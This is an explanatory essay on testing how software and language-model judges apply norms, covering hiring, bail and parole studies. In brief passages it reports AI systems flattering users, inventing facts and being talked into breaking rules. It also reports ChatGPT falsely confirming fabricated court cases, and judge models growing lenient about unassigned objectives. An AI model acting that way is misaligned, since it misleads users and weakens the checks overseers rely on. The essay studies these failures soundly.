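Here *P*(*y*) is the share of judges who give verdict *y*. Entropy is 0 if all five agree, 0.72 if they split four to one and 0.97 if they split three to two. On the five most disputed rules, disagreement was at or near its highest when the judges had no strategy. Many strategies improved agreement on a rule against making unsupported assumptions about the user, but only a few improved it on the rule about humanity's benefit.

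Agreement still doesn't make a reading right, so whoever wrote the firm's rule has to decide whether "similar job" calls for a narrow one.

Principles can also conflict with each other. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) searched for such conflicts by having language models write more than 300,000 requests, each of which set two values from a list of 3,307 against each other. In one request, a user wants a paragraph promising the board, without caveats, that a move to cloud computing will halve the company's IT costs. A model can write the paragraph as asked or protect the business from a bad decision. Twelve models answered each request, and another model scored how strongly each answer favoured each value, from 0 to 6. The answers differed substantially on more than 70,000 requests.

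Five of the twelve models came from OpenAI, which publishes rules for its models' behaviour in a document called the Model Spec. Three judge models checked these five models' answers against it. By majority vote, the judges found that all five broke the rules on 0.7 per cent of the requests where the five differed least, and on 9.7 per cent of those where they differed most. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the rules are often at fault, because if five very different answers all fail, perhaps no answer could pass. This is reasonable, and they also found direct contradictions in the document. But they counted an answer as a failure if the judges called it "ambiguous", so an unclear rule produces failures partly by definition. Some requests may also be so difficult that all five models answered badly.

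The three judges often disagreed. Any two gave the same verdict about 70 per cent of the time, and their kappa was 0.42, near the bottom of the "moderate" range. When one judge's complaint was enough to fail an answer, all five models failed on 49.4 per cent of the most disputed requests, instead of 9.7 per cent. A firm using such judges to check its hiring software could find that the software broke company policy in about a tenth of difficult cases or about half, depending on how the firm combined the verdicts.

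### One rule at a time or all together

A single judge model can also contradict its own verdicts. In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026), Liao, Nadeem and colleagues simplified the Model Spec to 57 short rules, such as "Do not lie" and "Be warm". Six judge models, including the recent GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, applied the rules to 500 exchanges between a user and an AI system. Each judge assessed every rule both on its own and in a list of all 57. The researchers ran each test five times because the models' answers vary.

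When judges were given all 57 rules instead of a single rule, their verdicts shifted significantly for 65 to 79 per cent of the rules, depending on the judge. Almost all the shifts were towards leniency. In one exchange, a tired parent asked whether melatonin was safe for a 10-year-old and wanted a simple yes or no. The AI system suggested a dose and said it would probably try the drug for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found that this broke the rule against giving regulated advice when it was given only that rule, but found no violation when it was given all 57.

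Many of the largest shifts were on style rules, such as "Be concise and conversational", and probably do little harm. But all six judges also became less likely to find breaches of the rule against pursuing objectives the model was not given. Some also became more lenient about several rules that OpenAI does not let users or developers override.

Liao and colleagues then measured how often the overall verdict conflicted with the separate ones. They scored a violation as 1, "unsure" as ½ and no violation as 0. Since breaking any rule breaks the set, the overall verdict *Y* should equal the highest score for any single rule:

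*Y*(all rules) = max over *i* of *Y*(rule *i*)

This equation failed in roughly 10 to 30 per cent of exchanges with two rules and in 40 to 80 per cent with all 57. Part of the increase comes from having more chances for error, as it did for the labellers who answered three factual questions about each item. If a judge randomly reported a false violation in 1 per cent of separate checks, it would report at least one violation in about 2 per cent of exchanges with two rules but in 44 per cent with 57. This accumulation of errors can't explain the shifts on individual rules, because those results compare verdicts on the same rule.

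When the judges had to list a verdict for each rule and then give an overall one in the same reply, the overall verdict almost always matched the individual ones, so combining verdicts did not cause the difference. It arose because the judges assessed the rules differently when they saw them together. A firm that trains a model on one principle at a time, as in *Constitutional AI*, and later checks the model's work against the whole company policy would therefore train on the stricter reading and check against the more lenient one.

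Liao and colleagues tried several remedies.

| Remedy | Effect on inconsistency |
|---|---|
| Make the judge give a verdict on every rule before the overall verdict | Fell for three judges, rose for two |
| Restore the Model Spec's five levels of priority | Fell for three judges, rose for two |
| Train one judge, Gemma 4, to match its own separate verdicts | Fell from 71 to 38 per cent |
| Rewrite the rules and keep the same judge | 18 to 21 per cent of exchanges became consistent and 4 per cent became inconsistent |

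The training gave Gemma a higher reward the more likely its overall verdict was to match its verdicts on individual rules. This changed 36 per cent of its overall verdicts but under 4 per cent of those on individual rules. In the rewriting, one program revised the rules while another searched for cases that were still ambiguous. The two best versions both added explicit priorities and exemptions. Liao and colleagues advise people to check such revisions, since a program seeking agreement could change what a rule means.

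Some of this inconsistency may not be error, because one norm can properly limit another, just as one provision of a statute can limit another when lawyers read it as a whole. "Be concise and conversational" seems to rule out a ten-page answer, even if the user asked for a detailed report, unless it is read together with "Adapt length and structure to user objectives". In that case the lenient verdict is right, and training the judge to match the verdicts it gives on each norm separately would make the judge worse.

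Liao and colleagues accept that context can matter, but reply that legal systems usually settle conflicts between rules openly, whereas a judge model settles them without anyone noticing. This is a good reason to write down which rules take priority, especially for rules that should have no exceptions. It doesn't show which of the shifts were mistakes, because nobody has established the correct judgments for the 57 rules. The melatonin case does look like a mistake. According to a summary of its reasoning, Claude Haiku 5.5 considered whether the reply was medical advice and noted that it lacked a safety warning, but cited no other rule that would excuse it.

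### Who is likely to be chosen, and who should be?

A model that applies a norm also has to distinguish between what people do and what they ought to do. Bhargava, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Demographic Discrimination*, tested this with 697 pairs of people with identical qualifications. One person in each pair is from a historically favoured group, usually a white man. The other might be a Black working-class woman or an older applicant. The pairs cover hiring, housing, education, criminal justice, customer service and online content moderation. Each model had to say who was likely to get the better outcome and, separately, who should get it.

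The benchmark has three measures:

- The normative engagement rate (NER) is the share of "should" questions on which the model treats both people equally.
- The normative leakage rate (NLR) is the share of "likely" questions on which it does the same.
- Normative–descriptive separation (NDS) is NER minus NLR.

A model that always predicts unequal treatment but never recommends it has an NDS of 1. A model that predicts equal treatment as often as it recommends it has an NDS of 0.

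| Model | NER, hiring | NLR, hiring | NDS, hiring | Average NDS, all six fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.41 | 0.26 | +0.15 | +0.55 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.15 | 0.03 | +0.12 | +0.52 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.03 | 0.10 | −0.07 | +0.43 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.55 | 0.08 | +0.47 | +0.42 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.65 | 0.89 | −0.24 | +0.06 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.56 | 1.00 | −0.44 | −0.14 |

The same six models all scored between 91 and 95 per cent on BBQ, a standard test for stereotyping, but they differ a great deal on the new benchmark.

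Much of the models' apparent failure in hiring came from following an instruction. The "should" question in that field ended with "You must select one candidate", so a model could treat the pair equally only by ignoring that sentence. When the researchers removed it from all the questions that had it, the rate of equal recommendations on those questions rose from 22 to 94 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 53 to 100 per cent for GPT-5.5.

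GPT-5.5 also predicted equal outcomes for all 150 pairs of job applicants. This is probably a poor description of the labour market, since field experiments with matched applications have found discrimination in hiring. But the benchmark does not measure accuracy, and it counts a refusal to guess as an equal answer, so a cautious model can get a low score.

When the models did choose one person, the order of the candidates strongly affected the choice. Bhargava and colleagues scored the direction of the choices from −1, if the model always picked the disadvantaged person, to +1, if it always picked the favoured one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored +0.68 on hiring recommendations when the favoured person came first and −0.91 when they came second. The average of the two scores, about −0.11, measures its preference between the groups, and half the difference, about 0.80, measures its preference for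 whoever comes first. All six models preferred the first person listed, and once the researchers averaged out the order, all six leaned towards the disadvantaged person in hiring.

Order also affected the philosophers in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's experiments, but a firm can correct for it more easily in software. If the firm always listed group A first, applicants from group B would lose places for no good reason. Shuffling the list would make the preference for the first name work much like a lottery, which is arguably a fair way to choose between two identical candidates. It would not remove the smaller preference between the groups.

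Small changes in wording also altered the scores. In a simplified version of the questions, removing "likely" reduced GPT-OSS 120B's average NDS from 0.51 to 0.06, even though the questions still began "In the real world".

The benchmark's norm of equal treatment is disputable. It follows the American law on disparate treatment, but a supporter of affirmative action may think the disadvantaged person should win a tie, and Rawls's concern for the worst-off can lead to the same view. Bhargava and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that NDS is meaningful on either view, because it measures only whether a model separates the question of who would be chosen from the question of who should be. This seems to overstate what NDS captures. A model that always predicted the favoured person would be chosen, and always recommended the other, would separate the questions perfectly but have an NDS of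 0, because it never gave an equal answer. Claude Opus 4.6 gave opposite answers to the two questions for 64 of the 150 hiring pairs, and these earned no credit.

In a related study, *Beyond Right and Wrong*, Rai, Kuang and colleagues (2026) asked 871 people how others would and should react to 450 everyday breaches of social norms, such as taking credit for a colleague's work. Six models then predicted whether people expected a sanction, such as gossip or a confrontation. A model's F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1, falls if it predicts sanctions that people don't expect or misses ones that they do.

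| Who reacts | Average F1 for what they would do | Average F1 for what they should do |
|---|---|---|
| Family and close friends | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| Colleagues and acquaintances | 0.56 | 0.46 |

Rai and colleagues suggest that models learn regularities of behaviour from text more easily than the expectations behind them. Another possible explanation is that people disagreed more about what should happen, which would make the majority answer harder for any model to predict, particularly in the scenarios that had only three raters. The answers are also opinions, so a model that departs from them is not necessarily wrong. Still, the models departed from them in a clear direction, expecting punishment where people would let things go. A firm that asks a model how its staff would want to treat a small lie on an application form would probably get a harsher answer than the staff would give.

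### Can an optimising system respond to norms at all?

Better drafting and training might fix many of these faults, but Sarma (2026) argues in *Agency and Architectural Limits* that they could never produce a system that responds to norms. Sarma defines a rule as an explicit instruction, such as "do not output X". A norm, such as "do not assert things without enough evidence", also covers situations that nobody listed. In this account, a system responds to norms only if it treats some limits as absolute, instead of weighing them against other goods, and can stop when it is about to cross one, even if continuing would score higher.

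Sarma argues that a system trained by reward can neither protect a value from being traded away nor truly stop. The reward is a single number, so all values are converted into the same units. If accuracy is worth 100 points, the system will sacrifice it whenever pleasing the user is worth 101. It can't truly stop because a refusal is just another output that scored well. The argument also applies to *Constitutional AI*, because its preference model turns principles into scores. A filter that blocks bad outputs does not help, because it controls the system from outside.

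Some evidence is consistent with this view. Liao and colleagues found that judges applied rules meant to be absolute more leniently when those rules appeared alongside others. But the argument is presented as a proof, and two of its steps are doubtful.

A single score can contain an absolute limit, at least against actions that are sure to break a rule. If pleasing the user can never earn more than 10 points and a violation loses 100, such an action is never worthwhile. But a 5 per cent chance of a violation loses only 5 points on average, so the system would accept that risk for a gain of 6. People face the same difficulty, since a recruiter who refused to take any risk of wronging an applicant could never reject anybody.

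The other doubtful step in Sarma's argument is the inference from how a model is trained to how it works afterwards. Training maximises a score, but the trained model computes its answers from fixed weights, normally without using that score. The dispute is over Sarma's claim that maximising an objective determines everything such a model does, whereas people use optimisation as only one of their tools. The supporting examples are models that flatter users, invent facts or can be talked into breaking rules. People also flatter, bluff and give in to persuasion, so these failures alone can't show that models lack a capacity that people have.

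Even if Sarma is right, decision-support software may not need this capacity. Customers can rely on a shop's scales, which have no commitment to honest trade, because inspectors test them. A firm whose recruiters remain responsible for the shortlist could likewise settle for recommendations that match the norm often enough in the cases the firm will meet. Sarma similarly recommends treating such systems as instruments and having qualified people check every important output.

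The comparison with scales is limited because scales measure one quantity, and an inspector can test them across their whole range. A hiring norm has to cover people its writers never imagined, like the woman from the shop, and good results on familiar cases are weaker evidence of how a model will apply the norm to her. It is also hard to call a model dependable if its conformity changes with the length of the policy or the order of the candidates, though a firm can look for and reduce both faults.

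The arrangement also depends on the people who check the outputs. Sarma warns that reviewers with quotas will start checking whether an output looks right instead of whether it is right. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), American lawyers filed a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. They had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it had replied that they were.

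## How can an encoded norm be tested, and does it improve decisions in use?

The firm can test its encoded hiring rule in two ways before anyone relies on it. Verification checks whether the program does what its specification says, and validation checks whether the specification captures the norm. Robodebt's software followed its specification, but the specification was unlawful. A program that passes both checks may still fail to improve hiring, because recruiters may ignore it when it is right or follow it when it is wrong. The firm therefore also has to study how recruiters use it.

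### Does the program follow its specification?

The simplest method is to run the program on test cases with known answers. The firm's rule depends on whether an applicant has a degree, has four years in a similar job, and lied on the form. These three conditions can combine in eight ways, three of which permit an interview, so a programmer can check them all. Most programs have too many combinations for this, so developers test a sample instead. A program that mishandles 1.5 per cent of files would still pass 200 randomly chosen tests about one time in 20. Good testers therefore add awkward cases, such as an applicant with three years and eleven months of experience.

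Formal verification uses logic to prove something about every possible input, for instance that nobody who lied on the form can get an interview. Dyoub and Lisi (2025), in *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation*, applied formal methods to the rules of an imaginary care robot whose patient refuses her medicine. The robot can accept the refusal, try again later or try immediately. They turned its rules into a Petri net, a diagram in which circles stand for statements and bars for the rules that connect them. They then traced which states the rules could lead to, looking for gaps, contradictions, endless loops and duplicate rules.

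A search for gaps could also help the hiring firm. It would flag the phrase "similar job" if the program didn't define which jobs are similar. But the programmer could close that gap by having the program compare job titles, and it would then pass the search while still rejecting the woman who ran her parents' shop.

Nobody can offer a comparable proof for a language model that reads the rule in English, partly because nobody has defined "similar job" mathematically. The firm can at least run the model several times on the same file. This is useful because *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) reports that language models acting as judges are inconsistent with themselves. If a model recommends the woman from the shop in seven runs out of ten, two runs will agree only 58 per cent of the time. Taking the majority of five runs makes the result more consistent in whichever direction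 the model already leans. It would raise her chance of a recommendation from 70 to 84 per cent, but if the model recommended her in only three runs out of ten, it would lower her chance to 16 per cent.

Another useful test is to change details that should make no difference to the result. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) describes a British benefits system, Universal Credit, that added up a claimant's wages over a month starting on the date of the claim. Someone paid £1,000 on 30 March and again on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month. The developers could have found this error by moving the start date and checking whether the calculated income changed. In hiring, the firm could reorder the sections of a CV and check whether the result changes.

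Such tests detect instability, but a model that rejects the woman from the shop every time would pass them. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), which applies measurement theory to language-model judges, treats such systematic errors as a validity problem.

### What does "qualified" measure?

Social scientists often study things they can't observe directly, such as intelligence or social class. They call these things constructs and measure them through things they can observe. Construct validity is how well the measurements capture the construct. Jacobs and Wallach argue that many of the harms people attribute to unfair software come from a mismatch between a construct and its measurements, and they divide construct validity into seven aspects. "Qualified" is also a construct, so the firm can check the audit's standard for each of the seven.

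| Aspect | What the firm could ask about "qualified" |
|---|---|
| Face validity | Do the verdicts look plausible to people who know the job? |
| Content validity | Does the standard cover everything that matters for the job, and nothing else? |
| Convergent validity | Do the verdicts agree with another sound measure of ability? |
| Discriminant validity | Do they also pick up something else, such as family wealth? |
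| Predictive validity | Do they predict relevant facts that the auditors didn't use? |
| Hypothesis validity | Do they fit what researchers already believe about skill, such as that practice improves it? |
| Consequential validity | What happens to applicants, and to the firm, if it uses this standard? |

One check would be to give all 200 applicants a short sample of the actual work and have people who don't know the audit's verdicts mark it. Suppose the results were as follows.

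| Audit's verdict | Group A: passed the work sample | Group B: passed the work sample |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified | 48 of 60 (80%) | 32 of 40 (80%) |
| Unqualified | 4 of 40 (10%) | 18 of 60 (30%) |

People labeled "qualified" pass at the same rate in both groups, but among those labeled "unqualified", people in group B are three times as likely to pass as people in the other group. Chance would produce a gap this large only about one time in fifty. The auditors may have required a degree that capable people in group B could less often afford. Obermeyer and colleagues made the same kind of comparison when they tested the software that ranked patients by predicted cost.

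The result would have consequences beyond the 18 files. If the firm adopted the work sample as its standard, 52 people in group A and 50 in group B would count as qualified, instead of 60 and 40. Because the two shares would be almost equal, most of the conflict between the fairness criteria would disappear. The firm would also have to recalculate how biased its recruiters had been.

But the work sample needs checking too. Jacobs and Wallach warn that agreement between two measures is falsely reassuring if they share a flaw. A risk score based on arrests will tend to match other scores based on arrests, even if arrests are a poor measure of crime. A work sample that rewarded people for having used one expensive piece of software might repeat the audit's mistake.

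A test also can't determine what the firm ought to mean by "qualified". One manager may mean able to do the job on the first day, and another may mean able to learn it within three months. Jacobs and Wallach call concepts like this "essentially contested". They criticise earlier work on fairness that assumed people's "true quality" could be read accurately from their data, because the assumption hides the choice between meanings. They think developers should state which meaning they are measuring, but needn't wait for everyone to agree on it. They also treat validity as a matter of degree, so the firm should expect evidence for and against its standard rather than proof that it is valid.

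### When the same experts write the rules and the test

Dyoub and Lisi's robot shows the use and the limits of asking experts to validate a system. The robot rates the patient's illness and mental state, estimates the risk of harm, and chooses an action. It uses fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true, so "the illness is severe" might be true to degree 0.9. Each rule has a confidence factor between 0 and 1.

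The robot's rules passed the search for structural faults. Dyoub and Lisi then compared them with a reference model containing the factors, rules and answers that domain experts expected. The robot's rules lacked one factor (the long-term consequences of missing the medicine) and a rule that used it. Dyoub and Lisi corrected this and ran two test cases.

In the first case, the illness was severe to degree 0.9 and the patient's mental state bad to degree 0.8. The experts expected "high risk" to be true to more than 0.7. The program takes the lower of the two inputs and multiplies it by the rule's confidence factor:

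min(0.9, 0.8) × 0.9 = 0.72

That was a pass. In the other case, the experts expected more than 0.7 for "try again later", but the calculation gave 0.64, so the test failed. According to their own formula, Dyoub and Lisi should also have multiplied by the last rule's confidence factor of 0.8, which would give 0.51, a clearer fail.

These checks were useful because the structural tests had missed both problems. However, the method relies on experts for both the rules and the reference model. Dyoub and Lisi don't say whether the same people supplied both, but the two sets of rules for assessing risk are identical, including their confidence factors, so comparing them could not have revealed a mistake in them. For example, both treat a mildly ill patient in a bad mental state as low risk. If that is wrong, perhaps because such a patient may be refusing out of despair, the robot will still match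 its reference model.

This is circular validation. It can show that a programmer misread the experts or that the experts forgot to mention something, but not that a belief they hold confidently is wrong. Dyoub and Lisi describe an older test, which a machine passes if enough of its answers match an ethicist's. That test has the same weakness. At the hiring firm, a panel that distrusts group B's colleges would write that distrust into the rule and then mark the program correct for applying it.

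### Held-out cases and appeals

The firm can partly avoid this circularity by testing the program on held-out cases, which nobody used to write the rule or adjust the program. If the program does much worse on them, its developers probably fitted it too closely to the files they used. New files can also contain situations that the rule's writers never considered. But if the original panel labels the new files, the labels will reflect that panel's shared beliefs. A different panel, preferably including people who know the colleges and jobs common in group B, should label the files before seeing the program's recommendations.

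Applicants who appeal can supply facts that no panel has, such as that illness caused a gap in a CV or that running a shop involved the same duties as the advertised job. But appeals are a poor way to estimate how often the system goes wrong, because they depend on who complains. The recruiters wrongly rejected six qualified people in group A and 12 in group B. If half of those in group A appealed but only a quarter of those in group B, the firm would receive three justified appeals from each group and might conclude that it treats them alike. Appeals would also miss the ten unqualified people on the shortlist, who have no reason to complain.

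To correct for this, the firm could have a separate panel review a random sample of rejected files, whether or not anyone complained. The panel would give only a second opinion, not a binding ruling like an appeal court's, so the firm would still have to decide which judgment to believe when the panel disagreed with the original decision.

### When more than one answer is defensible

Two sensible people can disagree without either being mistaken, for example over whether running a shop counts as a job similar to managing an office. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, call this indeterminacy. They studied how it affects the usual way of testing a language-model judge. In that test, several people rate each item, the developer treats the majority's answer as correct, and the judge scores a point each time it matches that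 answer.

The usual rating method makes each person choose one answer. If six raters say "not similar" and four say "similar", the two groups may firmly disagree, or all ten raters may think either answer is reasonable and pick one only because the form requires it. Guerdan and colleagues prove that no one can distinguish these two cases from the forced answers alone, even if the raters never make careless errors. They recommend asking each rater to tick every answer that could reasonably apply, or adding an option such as "maybe" for cases where both answers could.

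Forcing raters to choose one answer can change which model looks best. Suppose 70 of 100 files have a clear answer and 30 could reasonably go either way. Cautious raters who are forced to choose say "not similar" for all 30. Model X gets every clear file right but says "similar" for the other 30, while model Y agrees with the raters on those 30 but gets ten of the clear files wrong. Y then matches the raters on 90 files and X on 70, even though X made no mistakes on the clear files.

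| How the firm scores the judges | Judge X | Judge Y |
|---|---|---|
| Must match the forced answer | 70% | 90% |
| Any defensible answer counts | 100% | 90% |

Judge Y scores higher on the usual measure, although only Y made real mistakes. The final version of *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* examined 11 real rating tasks and nine commercial language models. It found that forced answers could lead a developer to select a judge that performed as much as 31 per cent worse than the one chosen by the paper's method.

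"Worse" here means that the judge's decisions are further from what people consider reasonable. The developer must still choose a cut-off, such as treating a comment as toxic if at least half of raters think "toxic" is a reasonable description. Guerdan and colleagues call this cut-off a policy decision.

Accepting any defensible answer could also hide discrimination in hiring. A judge might resolve every doubtful file from group A in the applicant's favour and every doubtful file from group B against the applicant. The judge would score 100 per cent because each answer is defensible, but the pattern would be discriminatory. The firm should therefore run a separate comparison of the two groups' results on the doubtful files.

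### A randomised trial of a risk score

All these checks test only the system. Researchers can find out whether it helps its users by showing its recommendations in some randomly chosen cases and withholding them in the others. Kosuke Imai and colleagues ran such a trial on American bail decisions and first analysed it in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020).

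The trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, tested the Public Safety Assessment, which uses a person's age and criminal history to score the risk that they will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. A fixed formula combines these scores with local policy, including how much risk the county will tolerate, to recommend either cash bail or a signature bond, a promise to return that requires no deposit.

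A later analysis, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), gives the numbers of decisions and recommendations from which these percentages can be calculated.

| | Judge did not see the recommendation | Judge saw the recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Formula recommended cash bail | 36.5% | 35.3% |
| Judge required cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% |
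| Judge's decision differed from the recommendation | 30.1% | 24.5% |

Seeing the recommendation made judges somewhat more likely to agree with it, but they required cash bail about as often as before. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the judges' decisions became no more accurate. They counted a decision as correct if the judge required cash bail from someone who would otherwise have misbehaved, or gave a signature bond to someone who would not.

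It may seem impossible to count these mistakes, since nobody knows what the people who had to post cash bail would have done with a signature bond. Random assignment gets around the problem. Suppose there are 100 cases with the score and 100 without it. Without the score, the judge gives 75 people a signature bond, and 15 of them misbehave while 60 do not. With the score, the judge again gives 75 people a signature bond, but 13 misbehave and 62 do not. Let *N* be the number in each set who would behave well with a signature bond. Nobody knows *N*, but random assignment makes it about the same in both sets. The judge's mistakes are the people who misbehaved plus the well-behaved people who had to post cash bail:

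- Without the score: 15 + (*N* − 60) = *N* − 45
- With the score: 13 + (*N* − 62) = *N* − 49

The score prevents four mistakes, whatever *N* is. In the real trial, this difference was close to zero.

The formula alone decided no cases in the trial, so the researchers could only calculate a range of possible results for it. The range was narrow enough to show that the formula alone would have made more mistakes about missed court dates and violent crime than the judges did. In particular, it would have required cash bail from more people who didn't need it. A large language model also did worse than the judges.

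Kleinberg and colleagues found that their model did better than judges in New York, but they could compare the two with the same number of people in jail. The Wisconsin formula recommended cash bail about ten percentage points more often than judges required it. When most people would behave well without cash bail, a stricter policy requires it unnecessarily more often, even if it ranks their risks correctly. Some of the formula's poor result may therefore come from the county's chosen level of caution, which officials could change without altering the scores.

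The result also depends on counting both kinds of mistake equally. A county that considered a violent crime ten times as bad as an unnecessary demand for bail might judge the formula more favourably. Ben-Michael and colleagues' method allows for unequal weights, but someone has to choose them. Some people given a signature bond remain in jail anyway, at the request of immigration or other authorities, and may appear to have behaved well only because they had no opportunity to misbehave.

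*Triage Score* (2026) applies a related method to a second randomised trial of the same assessment, held in Utah. It also takes account of police officers' written explanations for an arrest, since these can contain information that a numerical score leaves out.

### Are people right to override recommendations?

When judges in Wisconsin saw the formula's recommendation, they departed from it in 232 cases, being more lenient in 162 and stricter in 70. Overall, they made fewer mistakes than the formula about missed court dates and violent crime, so by this measure their overrides did more good than harm.

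Angelova and colleagues found the opposite for most of the judges they studied. The two studies used different algorithms and compared decisions differently, so neither can establish a general rule about whether judges should defer.

In *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li studied 15 firms that had introduced a job test for low-skilled service workers. Managers could hire a lower-rated applicant over a higher-rated one, and those who did so more often ended up with worse recruits on average. This suggests that many of the overrides came from mistakes or bias.

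"Worse" in that study meant that recruits left the job sooner. This is a sensible measure for a firm with high turnover, but it leaves out job performance and fairness. A manager might choose someone who serves customers unusually well and leaves for a better job within a year. Length of service would count that choice as a failure. She might also choose someone from group B because she knows the test undervalues that group's experience. Whether that person stayed or left early, length of service would not show whether the choice was fair.

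A firm that records only how often recruiters override its software learns very little. It would learn more by asking recruiters to write down why they disagree, then having a separate panel judge the disputed files without knowing which decision was the software's. If the panel often agrees with recruiters who cite work in a family business as their reason, the firm should change its rule.

### When people follow the software too readily

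Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice too readily. Fatigue, a heavy workload, poor training and a badly designed screen can contribute to it. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to trust an algorithm less than a person.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to enable human overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias, the only psychological bias the Act names. Laux and Ruschemeier worry that developers will treat this as a duty to display a warning, and argue that the measures should reduce the bias itself. They also note that the developer controls the screen and the instructions, while the employer controls the workload and the training. A recruiter who has to check 300 recommendations in a morning may know about automation bias and still accept them all. Strong warnings can also lead people to reject good advice.

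A recruiter who accepts 95 per cent of the software's recommendations may be showing automation bias, or the recommendations may be good. To tell the difference, the firm needs cases where the recommendation is wrong. Suppose recruiters working alone reject 20 per cent of clearly qualified applicants, but reject 45 per cent when the software wrongly advises them to. The bad advice has added 25 percentage points of error. This calculation requires a standard for the correct decision, because the firm must know which applicants are clearly qualified.

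Laux and Ruschemeier explain why this makes the duty hard to enforce. One bad decision is rarely proof that the software caused it, because the person might have made the same mistake alone. An expert witness could find from the time stamps that a recruiter approved 100 recommendations in ten minutes. That would suggest that the recruiter hardly read the files, but not that any particular approval was wrong. On questions of discrimination, the developer, the employer and a court may disagree about which decision was correct.

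### An experiment on parole decisions

In the laboratory, researchers can set the correct answers themselves. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) asked 48 Americans without legal expertise to decide whether to parole imaginary prisoners. Half were Black and half white, with equal numbers of men and women. Each participant made some decisions alone, some with advice labelled as coming from an AI system, and some with both the advice and a chart. The chart showed how strongly the AI system supposedly favoured one ethnic group, and which facts about the prisoners contributed to that bias.

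The simulated advice was right exactly half the time, so it contained no useful information. The researchers also made up the figures in the charts. They built the prisoners' profiles from the COMPAS data, giving the same criminal histories and outcomes to Black and white men and women.

| | Alone | With advice | With advice and chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions per person | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Correct decisions | 60.2% | 59.4% | 59.8% |
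| Agreement with the advice | – | 58.9% | 56.6% |
| Average gap in accuracy between Black and white prisoners | 26.6 points | 16.7 points | 11.1 points |
| Gap to expect from chance alone | about 27 points | about 19 points | about 14 points |
| Usability score out of 100 | 75.8 | 72.8 | 65.2 |

Gaps in accuracy shrank when participants used the charts, as did most of the other gaps Daish and colleagues measured. They conclude that the charts made decisions significantly fairer, but participants made four times as many decisions with the charts as they did alone, which probably explains the improvement. Someone who judges four Black and four white prisoners could easily get three right in one group and two in the other, a gap of 25 percentage points, without any prejudice. With 16 prisoners in each group, chance tends to produce smaller gaps.

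The chance row gives the average gap expected if people are right 60 per cent of the time about both groups. The actual gaps are no larger in any of the three conditions, so they provide little evidence of racial bias, even when people decided alone. Daish and colleagues report that a simulation before the experiment found no significant effect from the different numbers of decisions. That result is hard to reconcile with this arithmetic.

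They also found that when participants denied parole, they were right an average of 62.8 per cent of the time with the charts and 45.3 per cent when they decided alone. The lower figure is odd because exactly half of the prisoners reoffended, so if 60 per cent of all decisions were correct, more than half of all the denials must have been correct. The average of each person's percentage can be lower than this if some people denied parole only once or twice, or if the researchers counted people who never denied it as zero. The number of decisions may therefore have distorted this result as well.

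The experiment counted a decision as better if it matched the prisoner's recorded reoffending, and a set of decisions as fairer if the gaps between groups were smaller. A real parole board may also consider remorse, punishment or the victim's wishes. Many of the recorded outcomes were also partly invented, because the researchers copied one person's criminal history and outcome to profiles of another race or sex and gave those profiles a random age. A participant who reasonably expected younger people to reoffend more often could therefore be scored as less accurate, even though the Public Safety Assessment also uses age.

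The evidence on automation bias is more convincing. The advice was as likely to be wrong as right, so participants would have agreed with it about half the time if they had ignored it. They agreed with it 58.9 per cent of the time, so it influenced them somewhat. They couldn't know that the advice was worthless, and following it occasionally did little harm to their accuracy. The chart didn't significantly reduce their agreement with the advice, and it made the software harder to use. When asked how biased the AI system supposedly was, participants answered correctly 65 per cent of the time.

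A firm could run a similar test on its own recruiters by mixing invented applications, each with a deliberately wrong recommendation, into their normal work. The test would work well with an applicant who clearly has the required degree and experience. The firm couldn't use an application like that of the woman from the shop until it had decided whether she should get an interview.
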